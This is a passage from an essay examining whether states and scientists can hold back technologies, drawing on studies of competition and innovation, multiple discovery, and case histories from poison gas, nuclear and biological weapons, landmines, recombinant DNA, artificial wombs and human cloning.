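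However, rivalry motivated some of the civil funding in their figures. NASA received most of the additional civil money, and in the 1960s Congress funded it largely to beat the Soviet Union to the moon.

### Rivalry between firms

Competition between producers does not guarantee invention either. Hoffman notes that farmers in early modern Europe sold in highly competitive markets, yet their productivity barely grew. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) found an upside-down-U relationship in modern industry, with the most innovation at intermediate levels of competition.

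"Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship" (2005) measured innovation by the patents that British firms took out at the US patent office, and counted an industry as more competitive if its firms earned thinner profit margins. Innovation peaked in industries where margins averaged about 5% of sales. The paper's explanation, which a laboratory experiment in Zurich later supported, is that competition encourages innovation by firms that are level with their rivals and discourages it in firms that have fallen behind. As competition increases, more firms end up far behind, and eventually the discouragement outweighs the encouragement.

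Profit margins are an imperfect measure of competition, because a successful invention raises them. Aghion and colleagues addressed this by using changes in competition caused by policy, such as privatisations under Margaret Thatcher and the creation of the European single market. The pattern they found, in which innovation rises and then falls as competition increases, may still be specific to Britain. When the economist Aamir Rafique Hashmi repeated the analysis with American data in 2013, he found that innovation fell slightly as competition increased, with no initial rise.

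The growth of Chinese exports after 1990 gave economists a much larger change to study, and they reached opposite conclusions. In *Trade Induced Technical Change?* (2016), Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen studied firms in twelve European countries between 1996 and 2007. They used the removal of import quotas on particular products after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 as a change in competition that European firms had not caused. They report that the firms most exposed to Chinese imports took out more patents, used more information technology and became more productive, and that workers moved to more advanced firms. Together these changes accounted for about 14% of Europe's technological upgrading between 2000 and 2007.

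Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, matched three decades of American patents to the firms that owned them and found that patenting declined in industries that faced more import competition. Exposed firms also lost sales and profits and spent less on research. According to an earlier version of the paper, these firms shrank worldwide. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Chinese import competition lower American innovativeness?* (2017), patents by their foreign employees fell about as much as patents by their American ones, so the firms had not just moved their laboratories to China.

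Both results have weaknesses. Douglas Campbell and Karsten Mau re-examined the European data in 2021 and found that the evidence for an increase in patents was fragile. The American result depends on how Autor and colleagues adjust for trends that already differed between industries, such as the long boom in computer patents. If both findings are right, the upside-down U may explain the difference. A firm with healthy profits can respond to a new rival by inventing something, but one that is already struggling has to cut costs. This fits the American evidence, in which the decline was steepest among firms that were initially less profitable.

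These studies disagree about whether more competition helps, but in nearly all of them the rate of invention or adoption responds to something that governments influence, such as research budgets, import quotas or the rules for a common market. People can therefore choose to change that rate. It is harder to say whether they could reduce it to zero for a particular technology, and none of these studies observed governments that were trying to.

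### Whether someone else would have invented it

If one inventor or country holds back, the effect depends on who else is working on the same problem. The usual evidence is multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same invention or finding at about the same time. *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, published in 1922 by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 cases, including the observation of sunspots through telescopes by at least four astronomers in about 1611. Ogburn and Thomas argued that able people are always available, so the timing of an invention depends mainly on when its elements become available. In their view, someone was bound to put a steam engine in a boat once both existed.

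In the early 1960s, the sociologist Robert Merton and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and two had nine. Merton thought that even discoveries with one known author were usually multiples that publication had cut short, since scientists who learn that somebody has beaten them tend to drop the project and leave no trace of it. He still thought great scientists were important. The physicist Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, so in Merton's view it would have taken many other people to replace him.

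We cannot estimate how common simultaneous discoveries are from a list of them, because the compilers left out discoveries that only one person made. The compilers also had to decide when two inventions were the same. Two people who each put a steam engine in a boat may have built very different boats, only one of which worked well. Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter *Construction Physics*, avoided the first problem by starting from a list of important inventions of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and checking whether anyone else had attempted each one. He too found that independent attempts were very common.

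The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued in the late 1970s that chance could produce the same pattern. If many scientists each have a small, independent probability of making a given discovery, the number who succeed follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events that depends only on the average. Simonton collected 579 multiple discoveries, of which 449 had two discoverers, 104 had three and 26 had more. A Poisson distribution with an average of about 0.8 successes per possible discovery fits those figures fairly well.

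With that average, out of 1,000 possible discoveries, 449 have no discoverer, 359 have one, and about 191 have two or more. Multiples are therefore common, but far from universal. If one of the people who made a discovery had held back, the chance that at least one other person would have made it anyway is 1 − e^(−0.8), or 55%. The discovery is therefore far from inevitable, although somebody might still make it in a later period.

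The figure of 55% is probably too low, because Simonton's model leaves out Merton's point about publication. If scientists stop when they hear of a rival's success, the record contains fewer multiples than if they had all carried on. The estimate also depends on extrapolating from discoveries with two or more discoverers to those with one or none, which the lists do not cover.

A more useful question may be how long an invention would be delayed if one team dropped out. If teams work independently and each has a constant success rate of 10% per year, the average wait with *n* teams is 10/*n* years.

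| Teams at the start | Average wait | Average wait if one team stops |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 year | 1.1 years |
| 5 | 2 years | 2.5 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1 | 10 years | No invention |

Removing one of five teams lengthens the wait by six months, while removing one of two lengthens it by five years. The competition thesis is therefore strongest in crowded fields. If four of the five teams agree to stop, the wait rises from two years to ten, so an agreement can cause a long delay even if one team refuses to join.

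The example also shows why Merton distrusted the historical record. After the first of five teams succeeds, the chance that at least one of the other four succeeds within a year is about 33%. So in about two cases out of three, historians would find no second inventor within a year of the first, although four other teams had been working on the same invention.

Real teams differ in ability. If one team has a success rate of 40% a year and four others have 2.5% each, the average wait is again 2 years, but losing the leader raises it to 10. When a team drops out, its researchers may join other teams and shorten the delay, but the remaining teams may also relax and lengthen it.

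Many of the famous multiple discoveries come from a time when one person with modest equipment could do the work. Anyone with a telescope could see sunspots, for example. A project that needs billions of dollars or a rare material will have fewer independent teams, so each team's decision to stop will matter more. The older lists of multiple discoveries are therefore a poor guide to the most expensive modern technologies.

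### Whether a paused technology catches up

Even a long delay might achieve little if the technology then leapt forward to where it would have been without the delay. People have raised this worry about AI because chips could keep improving during a pause in model development. Once the pause ended, developers could use all the new computing power at once, and society would have less time to adjust than if progress had been steady.

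Suppose a technology improves by 20% a year, half of it through better designs and half through better inputs, such as chips or engines. Without interruption, it would become about 2.5 times as good in five years. If design work pauses for those five years while the inputs improve at their usual rate, the technology becomes about 1.6 times as good as soon as the pause ends, then continues improving at its old pace. It remains two and a half years behind schedule. It would catch up completely only if designers worked unusually fast after the pause or had kept working during it.

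Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of cost, output and performance in other technologies for such jumps, where something external interrupted a steady trend and fast growth then returned it to the earlier trend. The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it did not rise much until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once drivers put them in cars, the record rose rapidly for two years. It did not quite reach its prewar trend, and another pause followed.

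Other apparent examples had causes internal to the technology. Progress in optical cables stalled because the next generation needed three technical changes at once, and then it recovered. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts as physicists exhausted one design and found another. These cases are weak evidence about what happens when a government lifts a ban.

Heninger offers several reasons why catch-up might be rare. Governments seldom lift restrictions completely. During a ban, investors move their money elsewhere and students choose other careers, so a field may need years to rebuild. Inputs may also improve more slowly if the paused technology was one of their main uses, as AI is for advanced chips. In the United States, the cost of nuclear power fell during the 1960s and then rose as safety rules tightened. Even people who want looser rules hope for something like the old prices,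 and do not expect reactors to become as cheap as they would be now if the 1960s trend had continued.

His search counts against the idea that a pause is automatically useless, but it is weaker evidence than several hundred graphs might suggest, because very few of them included a pause imposed from outside and even fewer included a ban that a government later lifted. The land speed record is also a poor model for a technology that states badly want, because few people spent much money on it.

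Warships would be a closer comparison, since treaties limited them between the world wars and several navies then expanded quickly. Heninger looked at the total tonnage of the major fleets and found something like catch-up in the American figures and perhaps the Italian ones, but not in those of the other great powers. The data contained obvious errors, and he decided they were too unreliable to use. Better figures might not settle the matter, because the United States would have built many ships once it was at war with Japan, whether or not a treaty had limited it earlier.

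## Case histories of weapons

Weapons are the hardest test of restraint because a state that gives up a weapon its enemy keeps may lose a war, while a state that gives up a civil technology loses money or comfort. The same questions apply to every case: who could have built the weapon, what advantage they expected, why they stopped, how long they held back, and who cheated.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

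Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543. Within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers and generals were winning battles with them. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin described how, after the Tokugawa family unified the country, its shoguns required gunsmiths to have licences, orders dwindled, and the samurai went back to the sword for more than two centuries. He attributed this partly to social reasons. A farmer with a gun could kill a swordsman who had trained all his life, and the sword marked the samurai's rank. The change was also less risky for Japan because the country was hard to invade.

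Historians of Japan have disputed much of this. The shoguns restricted guns but never abolished them, and the lords' armies kept units of gunners. David Howell's "The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan" (2009) describes villages where farmers owned many guns and used them against wild boar and deer. Guns did stop improving, but for the simpler reason Hoffman gives, that the shoguns had no rivals left. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese lords hurried to buy modern rifles, and by 1868 they were fighting a civil war with them. The case fits the competition thesis well, because military progress slowed when rivalry ended and resumed when it returned.

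### Poison gas

By 1907 most of the great powers had promised not to use shells designed to spread poisonous gas, although any country with a chemical industry could have made them. Haldane (1925) writes in *Callinicus*, a defence of chemical warfare, that none of these powers had prepared for gas warfare when war broke out in 1914. In April 1915, German troops released chlorine from cylinders, which the wording of the promise did not forbid. Britain replied with gas five months later.

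Haldane, who had tested respirators on himself in 1915, thought that banning gas was a mistake. Mustard gas caused 150,000 casualties in the British army, but fewer than 4,000 of them died and only about 700 became permanently unfit. By his figures, shells killed one man for every three they put out of action. He concluded that gas would make wars shorter and less deadly. He wanted Britain to denounce the agreement against gas signed in Washington in 1922, but not to violate it in the meantime. *Chemical Warfare* (1925), a review in the Spectator, called his book "gruesome".

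His figures come largely from soldiers who had gas masks, and armies that adopt gas still use shells. He also reported that survivors had not developed the predicted cancers, but later research established that mustard gas causes cancer.

*Callinicus* is also hard to reconcile with *Daedalus*, in which Haldane expected competing nations to keep the advantages that research gave them. Two years later he complained that they were throwing one away. He blamed ignorant politicians, sentimental civilians and "Bayardism", his name for professional soldiers' attachment to the weapons they know. Bayard, a French knight, treated captured knights with courtesy but had musketeers put to death. Haldane says that a British general turned down mustard gas in 1915 when he heard that it would disable enemies without killing them. By the time he wrote, the army no longer taught every soldier how to defend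 himself against gas. So people inside a state can keep it from using a weapon that would help it against its rivals.

Haldane doubted that professional soldiers could safely try to freeze the art of war, because opponents who used all the resources of science and fought "dirty" might overthrow them. This is the selection argument applied to armies, and because of it he thought someone would probably use gas against British soldiers or civilians in a future war.

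The Second World War did not support his view. In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, governments promised not to use gas in war, but they could still make and store it, and many reserved the right to use it in retaliation. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against enemies who could not retaliate on the same scale. The great powers in Europe built up large stocks but never used them on each other's armies. Germany had also invented nerve agents, which were far deadlier, but its experts wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military planners to consider gas attacks on German cities. They advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate.

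This restraint applied only to deployment, while research and production continued. The rivalry itself created the fear of retaliation that kept the weapons in storage. That fear did not protect people who could not retaliate, such as the Kurds of Halabja, where Iraqi aircraft killed thousands with gas in 1988. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, went further by banning possession and sending inspectors. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stocks that members had declared. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of an American attack, but continued to use chemical weapons.

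Haldane was also wrong about the atomic bomb, a far more powerful weapon. He wrote that if people could use the forces inside the atom, he knew of nothing short of divine intervention that would save humanity from annihilation. But he thought the problem of using them would still be unsolved when a successor of his was lecturing to holidaymakers on the moon. The bomb arrived twenty years later, 24 years before anyone walked on the moon. Governments cannot agree in advance to forgo a weapon that their experts think impossible.

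### Nuclear weapons

The United States started its atomic bomb program because it feared that Germany would build a bomb, and it built the first ones in 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. India tested a device in 1974, and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, within weeks of a second round of Indian tests. This history largely fits the competition thesis, both among the great powers and between India and its rivals, China and Pakistan.

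Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons held back. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had them. He had a reason to pick alarming numbers, because he wanted a treaty to ban nuclear tests. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts nine nuclear-armed countries. It estimates that they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, compared with about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, although the number available for military use had grown by roughly 130 in a year.

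Bleek, in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, finds that 31 countries at least explored the idea of a nuclear weapons programme. Of these, 17 launched one and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. The tenth is South Africa, which later dismantled its bombs. So 14 countries stopped before they had a programme, when they had little to give up, and only seven launched one without obtaining weapons. Countries stopped at very different stages and for different reasons:

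| Country | How far it got | Nuclear-armed ally | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Advanced design work by the mid-1960s | None | Cost, doubts about military value, opposition at home |
| South Korea | Tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium in the 1970s | United States | American threats to reduce support |
| Argentina and Brazil | Each learned to enrich uranium | Neither had an ally's nuclear protection against the other | Civilian governments agreed to inspect each other from 1991 |
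| South Africa | Six bombs | None | War in Angola ended, isolation, approach of majority rule |
| Libya | Bought equipment and a bomb design | None | Sanctions, fear of attack, a deal with the United States and Britain in 2003 |
| Ukraine | Inherited about 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads | None after independence | No independent means of launching them, foreign pressure, money and assurances |

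*The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) explains much of this pattern by considering a state's allies and enemies together. The paper argues that a state wants the bomb if it faces a grave threat that no ally will reliably deal with. To get it, the state must also be strong enough, or well enough protected, to avoid an attack while building it. South Korea had an ally that could offer protection and threaten to withdraw it. Iraq had neither an ally nor enough strength, and Israel bombed its reactor in 1981.

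Rivalry can therefore stop a weapon from spreading, because a state's enemies have the strongest reason to prevent it from getting one. Their efforts do serious harm, however, and can backfire. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and accept inspections. Iraq, Libya and North Korea broke these rules while members, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. In November 2026, after American and Israeli attacks on Iran, Iranian members of parliament debated leaving the treaty too, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

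### Biological weapons

Biological weapons need far less industry than nuclear ones, so many more countries could have built them. The United States had worked on them for a quarter of a century when President Richard Nixon renounced them in November 1969, without waiting for any other country. American trials had suggested that such weapons could work over wide areas. But Nixon's advisers thought the weapons added little to the nuclear arsenal, and a cheap means of mass killing would help poor countries more than rich ones, so the United States stood to gain if nobody had them.

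The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 turned this unilateral restraint into an agreement, but without inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Some Soviet officials had apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating as well. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments began to grasp the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

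It is hard to think of a worse violation of an arms treaty than the Soviet biological weapons programme. The programme is a strong argument against relying on promises that nobody can check, but a weaker one against restraint itself. The United States went without biological weapons for two decades while its main rival built them, and did not resume its own programme when it found out. The Soviet Union gained no visible advantage. It could not threaten anyone with weapons it kept secret, and because they were secret, nobody felt obliged to copy them. However, American leaders could take the discovery calmly because they still had nuclear weapons.

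### Blinding lasers

In the early 1990s several countries were developing portable lasers that could blind soldiers. The US Army was close to producing one that fitted on a rifle, and a Chinese company was advertising another. In October 1995 governments agreed to a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the Pentagon cancelled its rifle-mounted laser the same month. No army has openly fielded such a weapon since.

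Governments thus gave up blinding lasers, a weapon that worked, before any army had used them on a large scale. The International Committee of the Red Cross had campaigned by describing what lifelong blindness would mean, and officers could easily imagine their own soldiers coming home blind. But governments gave up little, because a soldier who can point a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead. Armies may also still use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs, dazzle people temporarily and damage enemy sensors.

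### Landmines and cluster munitions

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also called the Ottawa Convention, bans making, storing, transferring or using mines that a person sets off by stepping on or near them. Almost any country can make such mines, and armies value them because they slow an attacker cheaply. The treaty had 166 members at its height. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but Russia's western neighbours did. Lithuania became a member in 2003, Estonia in 2004, Latvia in 2005, and Finland and Poland in 2012 (Delval and Rogers, *Legality and Reality*, 2026). For years these five countries gave up a weapon that Russia, the neighbour they most feared, still had.

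Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states changed their minds about the landmine ban after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states said that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown significantly (Liang, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*, 2025). The Baltic states left the treaty that December, and Finland left in January 2026. Poland's exit took effect on 20 February (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). In March 2025, Lithuania had also become the first country to leave the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area.

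Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, describes two further setbacks. In July 2025 Ukraine said it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension and bars withdrawal during a war. The other members rejected the move. In December, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled limits on American use of mines. The United States had never joined the treaty but until then had largely followed it. It had produced no new mines, had used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and had transferred none abroad until it supplied Ukraine in 2024.

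Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the increase to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The five withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty cannot explain the figure, because the first took effect in the last days of the year.

These exits are the clearest recent case of restraint failing under threat. The treaty let members leave on six months' notice, and the five that felt most exposed left when they thought they might need the weapon. About 160 countries remain, but most are not preparing for a Russian invasion. Still, the five had held back for 13 to 22 years, and they left because Russia had become more dangerous, not because mines had improved.

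### The weapons nobody built

Most well-known cases involve weapons that somebody built or nearly built. Maas argues in his Verfassungsblog survey that this distorts our view of history. In one of the two kinds of case he collects, people took decades or even centuries to adopt a technology within reach. Some overlooked it, as weavers overlooked the flying shuttle for five thousand years. Others wrongly thought the law forbade it, as with mechanical sawmills in England. Quarrels between officials delayed India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's first long-range missiles. Local tastes, government policy and earlier investments in other technologies caused other delays.

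The other kind consists of projects that governments considered or began and then dropped. The United States gave up nuclear-powered aircraft, a cruise missile with a nuclear engine, and several schemes for missile defence in space. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a 10-gigaton bomb, with about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", radioactive material that an army would scatter over its enemy. Maas also includes in this group most of the nuclear weapons programmes that countries considered or began.

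He thinks the true number is probably higher. People remember new weapons and broken treaties, while a proposal that a committee rejected may survive only in a footnote or a secret file. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned project would never have worked, and that the government would have raced to build it if it had been workable. Both habits would make restraint look rarer than it is.

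Famous weapons alone are a poor basis for judging how often states show restraint, but that does not tell us how many real cases of restraint are missing. Armies turn down most inventions they are offered because the ideas are bad, so a search through the archives could add hundreds of abandoned weapons to the list and very little evidence of restraint. Secrecy can also make restraint look more common than it is. For most of two decades, the Soviet Union appeared from outside to be keeping its promise on biological weapons while secretly breaking it, and other governments may be hiding violations now. A fairer test would start from a list of weapons that military planners rated highly at the time and count how many their governments built.

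Maas concedes part of this. Besides the cases explained by cost, doubt or redundancy, he attributes others to political instability, infighting or diplomatic bargaining. He finds real concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure only "in a few cases". He nevertheless concludes that there has been more restraint than rational self-interest would predict, a claim that depends heavily on those few cases. He also concludes that there has been more restraint than people often expected at the time, which fits Kennedy's warning.

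Some of the entries are also weaker examples than they appear. Maas lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, but historians dispute this account. Governments have revived other projects. American work on interceptors in space ended in the 1990s and resumed in 2025. The United States dropped its nuclear-powered cruise missile in 1964, but Russia announced one in 2018 and reported a test flight of 14,000 kilometres in October 2025. The United States has not built one in response, however, so the missile is also evidence that states do not always match their rivals.

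Maas suggests that states find it easier to hold back on their own when a project takes many years, has an uncertain payoff and earns nothing during development, when one institution controls it, or when the public dislikes it. The nuclear-powered aircraft had most of these features, which he thinks are weaker or missing in AI.

### Whether states gave up anything they needed

A sceptic can accept all these histories and still deny that they show much restraint. On this view, states give up weapons that are useless, that duplicate something better, or that an ally will use on their behalf. *Not Stuck with Nuclear Weapons*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, uses part of this idea to make a hopeful argument that people need not force a dangerous technology out of existence, because they abandon it once it is no longer useful.

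In a large share of the cases, states had little need for the weapon. Teller's bomb was too big for any sensible target. The United States had nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones, and South Korea had American troops on its soil when it gave up its nuclear weapons programme. By the 1990s the great powers saw little use for chemical weapons. The landmine withdrawals support the sceptic most directly, since five countries left the ban soon after landmines became more valuable to them.

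To avoid circular reasoning, however, the sceptic needs independent evidence of a weapon's value, such as what officials said at the time or what rivals were willing to spend on it. On that evidence, several cases do not fit easily with the sceptic's account.

Germany had working nerve agents but did not use them, even when it faced complete defeat in 1945. Nothing else in its arsenal could replace them, and no ally was going to rescue it. Fear of retaliation probably explains much of this restraint, along with doubts about whether a retreating army could use gas effectively. If so, the weapon was valuable in itself, but the other side's ability to retaliate made it unattractive.

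The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people to work on biological weapons, so it evidently did not think them useless. The sceptic can still say that they were redundant for the United States, but then has to explain why they were not redundant for the Soviet Union, which also had a huge nuclear arsenal.

Sweden gave up its nuclear programme although it lay close to the Soviet Union, belonged to no alliance and had officers who wanted the bomb. Swedish leaders may have privately counted on American help, which would support the sceptic's account. More recent events fit that explanation less well. Tytti Erasto of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told DW that the nuclear policies of Finland and Sweden have changed drastically since the invasion of Ukraine and their entry into NATO. Both countries supported nuclear disarmament before they had a formal ally with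 nuclear weapons and became more interested in nuclear deterrence afterwards. Finland likewise gave up mines while it was outside NATO and took them back after joining. In both cases the perceived threat explains the timing better than having an ally does.

Argentina and Brazil were long-standing rivals, and each could have gained prestige and some advantage by building a bomb first. Instead, they opened their nuclear facilities to each other, a clear case of coordinated restraint. The strongest objection to this example is that war between them was unlikely anyway.

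Ukraine is the most troubling case. By 1996 it had sent its last nuclear warheads to Russia, in return for compensation and for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine could not have launched the missiles on its own in the early 1990s, and keeping them would have isolated a new and nearly bankrupt country. But it could probably have taken control of some of them with time, and many Ukrainians now think that giving them up was a mistake.

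The case counts against the claim that states never give up something they may need. It also supports the fear behind that claim, which is that a state may suffer for holding back. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons. Libya's ruler gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 and fell to rebels with NATO air support in 2011.

### Whether an invention can be undone

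*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) challenges the belief, held by many people, that nuclear weapons cannot be "uninvented" because people would still know how to build them even if every nuclear power disarmed. The paper distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down and preserve in books, from tacit knowledge, which people have to learn by practice or from someone who already has it. Most cyclists, for example, cannot explain how they keep their balance, and nobody learns to ride from a list of instructions. A tacit skill can disappear when the last people who have it die without teaching it to others.

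Mackenzie and Spinardi draw part of their evidence from attempts to copy the American bomb. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their newspaper summary of the research, recounts that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945. Soviet scientists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave the project top priority, but they still took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent the original. Britain took longer still, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. Both countries also had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material, so missing skills account for only part of the delay.

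The version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and former members of American weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that computer programs could not replace judgement, and only a few dozen people in the United States were fully experienced designers. During a pause in testing that began in 1958, some senior staff left and younger ones came to trust their calculations more. After testing resumed, an experiment showed that the calculations had badly underestimated how much some weapons changed with age.

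A later episode supports the argument. Around 2000, American officials needed more of a secret material called Fogbank to refurbish old warheads. According to a 2009 report by the US Government Accountability Office, the government had kept few records of how to make it, and almost everyone with the expertise had retired or left. Recovering the process delayed the refurbishment by at least a year and cost tens of millions of dollars. However, the United States did recover the process, and it had never stopped maintaining nuclear weapons.

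MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons not to expect too much from forgetting how to build nuclear weapons. Everyone would still know that a bomb is possible, which the first builders did not. Engineers could draw on relevant skills from nuclear power and conventional weapons. Nobody can rule out that a small group with stolen or purchased nuclear material could find a shortcut to a crude device.

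They conclude only that the need for tacit knowledge would slow rearmament and might steady an unstable situation. After a gap of perhaps two generations, a country that wanted to rebuild its arsenal would need years of conspicuous work. Other countries might notice in time to respond, which would make cheating less tempting. But a country that secretly kept its experts employed would have a long lead over countries that had honestly let theirs go. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of skill as only one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, which also means dismantling its materials and institutions and changing what the weapons mean to people.

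The protection also depends on how hard the weapon is to make. Landmines are so easy to make that Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start producing new ones as soon as they left the treaty.

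## Case histories of civil and dual-use science

In civil science the pressure to continue comes mostly from money and prestige, and sometimes from patients. Haldane thought capitalists would protect research because it paid, so limits on potentially profitable research test that half of his argument. Most of the cases come from biology, where many people have objected to the work itself as well as to its dangers.

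### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists in California learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a common gut bacterium, but postponed the experiment when colleagues objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses.

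As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied with the request, although no law required it. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with rules. Experiments that seemed more dangerous required stricter precautions, and scientists were to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines for the scientists it funded. It began to relax them in 1979, after no harm had appeared.

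Researchers gave up little by pausing. The pause covered two kinds of experiment and lasted seven months before the conference, with the prospect of resuming the work. Few laboratories had the skill to do these experiments, and their leaders knew each other and depended on the same few funders. The field also had hardly any commercial money yet, since Genentech, the first company built on the technique, was not founded until April 1976.

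The rules came under strain once there was money to be made. Three American teams raced to make insulin in bacteria. The guidelines restricted work with natural human genes, so Genentech and its partners assembled the gene from chemicals and succeeded in 1978. A Harvard team ran its experiment in a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, the British centre for chemical and biological defence, but failed. A team in San Francisco used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results and started again. Competition therefore led to one breach and some expensive workarounds, but the rules still shaped how all three teams worked.

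Asilomar is good evidence that a small group of scientists can pause their work for a few months. People often cite it as proof that scientists can restrain themselves, but it offers little evidence about whether they can give up a technology, because nobody there proposed that. The pause also did not reach everyone who mattered, since the Soviet biological weapons programme was secretly adopting the same methods in those years.

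### Haldane's forecast of birth outside the womb

In *Daedalus*, Haldane presents dated predictions as an essay by a Cambridge undergraduate 150 years in the future. In the essay, two scientists produce the first child grown outside a womb in 1951. France officially adopts the method and by 1968 is producing 60,000 children a year, although the Pope and the Caliph have both condemned it. By the student's time, around 2073, women give birth to fewer than 30% of British children.

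Nobody has yet grown a human being from fertilisation to birth outside the body. Scientists have managed parts of the process at each end, but not the stretch in between, which is most of a human pregnancy. The first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978, and more than ten million have followed, but doctors transfer the embryo to a womb within about a week. In 2017 researchers in Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in bags of fluid, hoping to help babies born very early.

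In 1979 an American ethics board proposed that scientists should not grow human embryos for more than 14 days. Britain wrote the rule into law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it. For decades the rule did not restrict research, because embryos in a dish died sooner than that. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York kept some alive for 12 or 13 days and then stopped because of the rule. It began to weaken soon after it first constrained research. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its blanket ban on going further, and Britain's fertility regulator has since recommended a limit of 28 days.

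The 14-day rule explains little of Haldane's error, however. Mouse researchers face no such rule, and they have not grown a mouse from fertilisation to birth outside a womb either. The placenta is very hard to replace, and the best-known attempt, in Israel in 2021, covered about six days of a pregnancy that lasts around twenty.

Haldane was also wrong about demand. In his story, artificial birth causes a sensation because deaths already outnumber births in most civilised countries. Deaths now outnumber births in Japan, Germany and Italy, among others, but none of these countries has tried to make up the shortfall with artificial wombs. They have cheaper options, such as immigration and family benefits. A possible national advantage did not persuade governments to pay for a technology that was difficult, unpopular and far from ready.

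IVF itself fits Haldane's expectations much better. The US government has paid for almost no research on human embryos since the late 1970s, and since 1996 Congress has barred it from funding research that destroys them. The lack of public money did not stop IVF, because American clinics could grow on patients' fees.

### Human cloning

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult's udder cell. She was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Within days President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning, though the United States still has no federal law against cloning a person. Britain made it a crime in 2001 to place a cloned embryo in a woman, and dozens of other countries passed bans. In 2005 the United Nations adopted an ambiguous, non-binding declaration against human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. A UNESCO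 working group later considered a binding convention, but no convention followed.

Even so, nobody has publicly presented a cloned child in nearly thirty years. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have cloned one but offered no evidence.

Most people lose nothing under the ban on human reproductive cloning. A few would-be parents lose a way to have a genetically related child, but using it would be very risky, because most cloned embryos of other species die before or soon after birth. The Chinese scientists who reported the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method in 2018 had placed 79 embryos in 21 females to get two healthy infants. Medical researchers once had a better reason to improve human cloning, because they wanted to make stem cells that matched a patient. In 2006 a Japanese laboratory found a way to make similar cells from ordinary mouse tissue, and researchers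 did the same with human tissue a year later, so most of that interest shifted to the new method.

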